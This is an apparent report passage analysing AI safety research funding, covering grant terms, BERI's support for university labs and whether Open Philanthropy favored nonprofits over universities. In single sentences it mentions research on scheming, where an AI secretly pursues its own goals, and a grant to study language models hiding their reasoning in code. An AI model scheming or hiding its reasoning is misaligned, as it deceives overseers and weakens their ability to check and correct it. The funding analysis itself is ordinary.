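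Some universities cannot hire on these terms. Schmidt Sciences gives the example of French law, which may require a university to have several years of salary secured before it advertises a postdoctoral position. Schmidt Sciences can pay for such positions in advance if the university provides evidence of the requirement, but apparently not if the university simply prefers to have the money secured.

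A laboratory whose students arrive late may have money left when its grant ends. Universities then ask for a no-cost extension, which gives them more time to spend the same award. Schmidt Sciences considers these requests individually and tells applicants not to count on an extension.

### Checks on foreign universities

Before Schmidt Sciences pays a foreign university directly, it must establish that the university is equivalent to an American public charity. A service called NGOsource collects documents from the university and makes the determination, and Schmidt Sciences covers the cost. A new determination can take up to 90 days, or longer if the university is slow to reply. Schmidt Sciences wanted teams in its 2025 call to start in the third quarter, but a foreign university that began the check on 1 July might not have finished until the end of September.

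A foreign team can avoid some of this by joining an American university's project and receiving a subaward. Schmidt Sciences prefers to send all the money to the lead institution because it thinks researchers usually get the money faster that way. But the lead university has to manage the partner and review its reports, and the partner has to wait for two institutions to process the money.

American tax rules may also require Schmidt Sciences to withhold part of a foreign award if the recipient uses it for activities in the United States. Schmidt Sciences advises foreign recipients to pay for American travel from other sources where possible. For a European computer science laboratory, this could include travel to present the project's results at an American conference. The right tax form may remove the problem if someone at the university knows about it.

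### Charities that buy and hire for laboratories

Funders can avoid some university charges by supporting students directly, as OpenAI hoped to do with part of its fellowship, or by paying a charity that provides services to the laboratory. The main example of such a charity in AI safety is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which received the small grants for Bowman's and Hadfield-Menell's research. Andrew Critch founded BERI in 2017, and it does not charge the university groups it helps, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. By July 2022 it had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy. The Future Fund had given it $100,000 before FTX collapsed.

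BERI buys equipment, software and food for its collaborators, arranges travel accounts and hires experts to help with research. A professor who wants a contractor for three weeks could ask BERI instead of persuading the university to create a temporary job. BERI says it has given more than $6 million in support of this kind to groups at Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017) explains an early grant of $403,890 for BERI's work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy had helped launch at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's staff had the impression that universities often find it hard to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help. They later recommended $250,000 for BERI to hire machine learning engineers for the center. Open Philanthropy says professors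 and students had convinced them that more engineering support would speed up the research. This evidence is anecdotal, and researchers will probably say yes when asked whether they would like more engineers.

A larger grant, of $1,126,160, paid for a computing cluster for the center and a part-time administrator to run it, according to Open Philanthropy. Avoiding overhead was probably not the main reason for using BERI here, since Berkeley could have charged at most about $102,000 under the 10 percent cap. BERI's ability to buy the machines and hire someone quickly may have been worth more.

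BERI's collaborators generally think it helps. It surveyed them anonymously in January 2022 and received 28 responses. According to BERI, respondents estimated that 35 percent of the projects it assisted would not have happened without it, and that another 54 percent would have happened more slowly or taken more of their time. They estimated that it made only 1 percent of the projects slower or harder. These estimates are best treated as anecdotal, because the respondents were getting free help and had an interest in its continuing, and nobody can be sure what would have happened to a project without it. Still, people who found BERI useless would have had little reason to keep working with it.

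A charity like BERI has its own overhead. The 2017 grant helped pay BERI's core staff as well as the people it hired for the center. The university also still bears many of the same costs, since an engineer on BERI's payroll may work in a university office. BERI can do little about a laboratory's largest expense, doctoral students' stipends and tuition, because these normally go through the university.

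BERI's university program is most useful for small or urgent needs. Open Philanthropy, which recommended $70,000 to enlarge the program's 2024 group, says it offers services that are "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". That amount would barely pay for one doctoral student for a year at the Texas prices, but it could save several laboratories weeks of waiting for equipment or a contractor.

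## Whether funders favored nonprofits over universities

Some people who work on AI safety think philanthropists have favored nonprofit research organizations over universities. This could mean that universities received less money in total, or that their grants were smaller, shorter or subject to stricter conditions. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest funder, and its published grants from 2022 to 2025 provide good evidence that conditions differed, some evidence that universities' grants were smaller, and much weaker evidence that universities received less money for research.

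### Who makes the complaint

The closest published version of the claim that funders favored nonprofits over universities is *The role of academia in AI safety*, an essay from an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good. According to the essay, the field's early culture centered on independent researchers and organizations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because the people involved thought academia was not ready to create a new field. The essay argues that safety should now become a respected academic subject, although it concedes that academia is slow and bureaucratic. It mainly criticizes the community's habits, but funders who belonged to that community may well have shared them.

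David Krueger, who has received money from both Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, was at Cambridge when he gave the interview *David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination*. He described "a lack of understanding and appreciation" on both sides between machine learning researchers and people worried about extinction. He doubted that technical research alone could make AI safe enough. He thought the world would also have to agree not to build or deploy some systems, which would require convincing many academics. This gives funders a reason to support universities even where a nonprofit would do the research better, though Krueger was not accusing funders of unfairness.

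Gavin Leech argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that the safety work of effective altruists is small even compared with one academic subfield. Because academic research on the safety of present systems overlaps with the long-term problem, he thought universities were already contributing a lot and might eventually contribute far more than everyone else. Some commenters disagreed, and one would much rather have had the effective altruists' work of the previous ten years than everyone else's. If Leech is right, a funder can achieve a lot by steering research that universities already do, but the same money probably achieves more at an organization devoted to the problem if the commenters are right.

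The complaint does not apply to every funder. Schmidt Sciences said it wanted to "elevate underutilized academic expertise in AI", and universities and academic institutes led nearly all its SAFE-AI projects. But it gives much less money. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in 2026, puts 2025 giving at about $400 million for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and $10 million for Schmidt Sciences. The comparison is rough, since the first figure includes policy and training and the second covers only the SAFE-AI awards. Still, a preference at Open Philanthropy would affect the field far more than the opposite preference at Schmidt Sciences.

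### The money in 2022

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a breakdown of its technical grants by type of recipient, but its 2022 grants can be sorted by hand, mostly from their titles. The table leaves out policy work. For the 2021 open call, whose grants were awarded in April 2022, it uses the $14.5 million that Open Philanthropy first announced.

| Recipients in 2022 | Total | Largest item |
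|---|---|---|
| Universities, professors and doctoral students, for safety research | $17.6 million | The open call, $14.5 million |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for research on AI trends and impacts | $13.3 million | A single grant |
| Nonprofit research organizations | $20.9 million | Redwood Research, $10.7 million |
| Training and community programs | $5.7 million | MATS, $2.0 million |
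| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), for university groups | $1.3 million | Computing for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, $1.1 million |
| Others, including individuals | $2.4 million | Hofvarpnir Studios, for a computing cluster, $1.4 million |

The grants in the table total $61.2 million. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, which sorted the same funder's grants by research subject, found $62.1 million for 2022, excluding evaluations, so the table probably omits very little.

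Whether universities or nonprofits received more depends on whether the MIT grant is counted. With it, universities received $30.9 million, about 50% more than nonprofit research organizations. But the grant's title suggests a study of how AI is advancing and affecting the world, rather than research on making AI safe. Anyone who excludes it for that reason should also exclude the grants to Epoch AI and AI Impacts, two nonprofits that study similar questions. Without these grants, the totals are nearly equal, at $17.6 million for universities and $18.6 million for nonprofits.

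Other choices change the result by a few million dollars in either direction. BERI is a charity, but university laboratories use what it buys, and counting that support as university money raises the universities' total to $18.9 million. Using Good Ventures' latest total for the open call would add another $2.1 million. In the other direction, the call's first list includes four people without an institution and one at a nonprofit, who could account for up to $5 million at the usual cap. Counting training programs as nonprofits would raise the nonprofits' total from $18.6 million to $24.3 million.

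I would not read much into a gap of $1 million that depends on so many choices.

### The money from 2023 to 2025

No comparable breakdown exists for later years. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* gives yearly totals, excluding evaluations, of $43.4 million for 2023 and a projected $10.8 million for 2024. The 2024 projection is over 80 percent below the 2022 total. It classifies most grants from their names alone and says to expect some errors. If the totals are roughly right, a professor who found it harder to get money in 2024 may have been noticing a general decline in funding.

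Some of the large grants in 2023 went to nonprofits. Epoch received $6.9 million and the Center for AI Safety $4.0 million, both for general support, and EleutherAI received $2.6 million for interpretability research. Open Philanthropy also contributed $5 million to its joint program with the National Science Foundation, and that program mainly funded universities. These examples do not show how 2023 funding was divided between nonprofits and universities, because the year's other grants have not been sorted in the same way.

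Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists each grant's recipient, subject, date and amount, but not whether the recipient is a university. The next table sorts grants for technical research, excluding training, by type of recipient for four periods in 2024 and 2025. It uses the database and, for 2024, Good Ventures' list of grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Coverage of every period is incomplete, and the 2025 rows cover less than a fifth of the $157 million that Open Philanthropy gave to technical safety that year, so the table does not show annual shares.

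| Period | Universities | Largest | Nonprofit research organizations | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to October 2024 | $4.6 million | Maryland, $1.7 million | $1.7 million | Meridian, $1.0 million |
| January and February 2025 | $1.4 million | Berkeley, $0.8 million | $4.1 million | Epoch, $4.1 million |
| May 2025 | $4.8 million | Berkeley, $2.6 million | $1.1 million | Redwood Research, $1.1 million |
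| June 2025 | $6.0 million | Berkeley, $3.4 million | $11.6 million | OpenMined, $10.9 million |

The four rows total about $17 million for universities and $18.5 million for nonprofits. More than half of the nonprofits' money is one grant to OpenMined for secure enclaves, protected parts of a computer where outsiders could evaluate a model without its developer handing it over. Without that grant, universities received more than twice as much as nonprofits. A few missing grants could also reverse the comparison. A list by Open Philanthropy from about the same time includes $3.6 million to MIT for more research on trends and impacts, and about $1.6 million to Timaeus, a nonprofit, for operating expenses.

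Universities did well in the 2024 row because Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks. Maryland's grant was for a cybersecurity benchmark, and Princeton received $863,143 for one on AI research and development. The only university grant that wasn't for a benchmark was $622,167 to Oxford for replicating research on language models, which is less than nonprofits received. Someone who thinks benchmarks are only loosely connected to safety could therefore conclude that universities were neglected.

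Including training grants changes the comparison even more. In June 2025, BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, received $25.6 million in general support, more than the universities' total for all four rows. Good Ventures files the grant under global catastrophic risks, so a search for AI grants alone would miss it. That search would also miss some university money, including the $885,000 gift described in Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin — AI Safety Research*.

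Sorting grants by legal recipient can also divide one laboratory's funding between the nonprofit and university totals. According to Good Ventures, BERI received $59,400 for Anca Dragan's laboratory at Berkeley in January 2025, and Berkeley received $775,000 for the same laboratory in February. These sums are too small to affect the overall comparison.

The balance shifted toward nonprofits in 2026, when Coefficient Giving made very large grants to Resolution and Redwood Research. All the university grants it announced that year were much smaller.

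### Size and length

The largest nonprofit grants were much larger than a typical professor's. In 2022 Redwood received $10.7 million, while the average award in the open call was about $0.69 million. But Redwood is an organization, and a professor runs one laboratory. A nonprofit has to pay for all its researchers, rent and accountants, while a university already pays for the building and much of the professor's time. A grant to a laboratory therefore buys more students and experiments per dollar than one would expect from the two figures.

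University centers are a fairer comparison. The Center for Human-Compatible AI received about $12 million in 2021, more than Redwood received in 2022, though the money was meant to cover five years. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, later announced more than $30 million from several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and to start a technical governance division. Nonprofits seem to have had a better chance of growing very quickly, although some also received small grants. Meridian, for example, received $244,614 in June 2025 to study how to keep language models from hiding their reasoning in code.

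There is little sign that nonprofits received longer grants than universities. The 2021 call and the Texas gift both lasted two years, as does Redwood's 2026 grant. Some university grants ran longer, including those for the Berkeley center and for Elad Hazan's students at Princeton. After supporting the Center for AI Safety in April 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended an "exit grant" of $1,866,559, meant to cover about one year of operations. The end of a grant is also harder on a nonprofit, which may have to dismiss its entire staff, than on a professor, who may have to stop taking students.

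### General support

The clearest difference was in what the money could be used for. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy offered general support to existing research organizations only if they were outside academia. General support can pay for rent and administration, and a director who has it can drop a failing project and hire an engineer for a better one without asking the funder. A professor with a project grant has less freedom to change direction.

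This difference arises partly because general support for a university could pay for something unrelated to AI safety, such as a chemistry building at the University of Texas. The nearest equivalent is flexible funding for a center or laboratory, which Open Philanthropy sometimes provided. It funded the Center for Human-Compatible AI as a center and offered start-up packages to new professors.

The 2025 call had no obvious option for an established professor who wanted flexible money for an existing laboratory. They could request money for a project or research expenses, and perhaps persuade the staff to consider something else. This seems like a real gap, because the professors best able to use flexible money are often those who already have a good group. A nonprofit with a similar record could apply for general support.

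However, Open Philanthropy warned in its call that new organizations, including nonprofits, and new teams at existing organizations would face more checks and a higher bar than other applicants.

### What nonprofits can do better

Speed is the reason nonprofit leaders mention most. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even fast conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend time writing papers.

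The argument about slow publishing is persuasive, but it counts less against universities because academic machine learning researchers also post their papers online before review. Other people can usually read the results long before the conference. Hiring delays are probably more important. A nonprofit can advertise for an engineer at any time, while a professor has to wait for the next round of doctoral admissions. Students also need papers to graduate, so a professor can't easily ask them to spend a year building software that won't lead to one.

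Another advantage of nonprofits is in engineers and computing. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support" the training of frontier models, which takes more than 100,000 GPUs, hundreds of millions of dollars and a team of expensive engineers. But none of these safety grants would have let a nonprofit train one either, so his argument is better suited to doing some research inside AI companies.

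For smaller experiments, funders can solve much of the problem by buying computing for professors, although the professors will still need someone to keep the machines running. *David Krueger*, a write-up of a $200,000 grant, records that in early 2021 Krueger's group at Cambridge had fewer than two GPUs per member, none of them state of the art. By contrast, Good Ventures lists a May 2025 grant of $2,587,634 to Berkeley for AI safety computing. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that would rent about 118 GPUs for a year.

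Funders can also pay to reduce professors' teaching. Open Philanthropy recommended $94,600 to Johns Hopkins in April 2025 so that Anqi Liu could teach less while she explored and prepared for safety research, according to Longterm Wiki's *Johns Hopkins University — Course Buyouts*. The grant included a retreat for Liu and her doctoral students. Course buyouts are a cheap way to give professors the freedom from teaching that nonprofit researchers have, at least for a year or so. They work only if the department agrees and someone else can teach the courses.

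### What universities can do better

Universities train people for longer than nonprofits do. Krueger had seven doctoral students when he gave his interview, and the write-up of his computing grant gave a "steady pipeline" of new safety researchers as a reason for funding him. Nonprofits can also train people, as MATS does by pairing early-career researchers with mentors. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. The program is much quicker than a doctorate and probably better for someone who wants to start contributing within months. A doctorate gives a student years to become an expert, and it remains the usual way to become a professor who can train others.

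University researchers are also more likely to have their work checked by people who don't share their assumptions. Some researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the established conferences and so rediscover existing methods. Another paper that Transformer discusses compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with ape language research from 50 years ago. Its authors worry that a close-knit group of concerned researchers will overinterpret ambiguous behavior.

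Peer review is only a partial remedy. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them now have ChatGPT do their reviews that ICML, a major conference, has condemned the practice. A nonprofit could get much of the benefit of peer review by paying skeptical outsiders to examine its results, though few organizations like doing this.

Nonprofits have a harder time than universities staying independent of their funders. If one foundation supplies most of a nonprofit's budget, the director has to worry about that foundation's opinion whenever the organization publishes, whereas a tenured professor can lose a grant and keep the job. Staff also move between funders and the organizations they support. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has hired people from Coefficient Giving. Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, said such ties at least create the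 appearance of a conflict of interest, though its sources thought people generally handled them in good faith.

The permanence of universities is only a limited reason to favor them over nonprofits. A university will almost certainly outlast a small charity, but its professors may move to industry or change subjects when the money stops. If a professor leaves, the department may fill the post with someone who has no interest in safety.

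### Does overhead explain the pattern?

Overhead is a poor explanation for any preference funders had for nonprofits. With overhead capped at 10 percent, a doctoral student at the Texas prices costs Open Philanthropy about $74,000 a year. A nonprofit has to pay an experienced researcher a full professional salary, and general support also has to cover its administration. A funder that cared only about price would choose universities more often.

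The cap could still reduce the universities' share by making them reluctant to accept grants. But the strict rules at Harvard and Mount Sinai date from 2025, so they cannot explain who received money in 2022.

Delay is a more plausible reason for funders to prefer nonprofits. A funder worried about AI systems that might arrive within a few years would see six months of contract negotiation and recruitment as a serious drawback, even if it paid nothing extra for them. Yet Open Philanthropy sent most of the money for Dragan's laboratory directly to Berkeley and only a small part through BERI, the quicker route, so it evidently found the university's procedures tolerable for the larger sum. No funder appears to have published how many safety grants universities refused or delayed, so it is impossible to say how much the paperwork mattered.

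### Were there too few good academic applications?

In 2022, universities received $17.6 million for safety research, $16.3 million of it through two open competitions, the open call and the fellowship for doctoral students. The other $1.3 million included $343,235 for Carnegie Mellon to study adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) and $170,000 for Purdue to study language models. Nonprofit research organizations received about fourteen times that $1.3 million, even excluding Epoch and AI Impacts.

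One explanation is that academics did well when they had a clear way to apply, and badly when a grant depended on knowing the staff. Nonprofit founders often had friends and former colleagues among the grantmakers, and many professors probably did not. This would favor nonprofits even if staff fairly judged every proposal they saw. But staff may have sent professors who approached them in 2022 to the open call, which would exaggerate the difference. Staff also recommended a very large grant to MIT outside a competition.

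The supply of interested academics was probably small at first. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Peter Favaloro found few projects ready to fund before the 2025 call, though his search also covered nonprofits. A shortage of academics is a less convincing explanation for later years. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, called safety a "super, super hot topic" and said academia was not short of students.

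Open Philanthropy could settle much of this by publishing how many professors and nonprofits applied, how many of each it funded, and how its staff rated the proposals. If professors rarely applied, their share of the money would mostly reflect how few applied. If they applied often and were rejected more often than nonprofits with similarly rated proposals, the complaint that it favored nonprofits would be much stronger.

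Funders partly determine how many good academic applications they receive. Liu at Johns Hopkins, for example, received money to prepare for safety research before she had a full project to propose. A funder that makes many such grants can expect more good applications from professors a year or two later, while one that waits for finished proposals will mostly hear from people who already work on safety.
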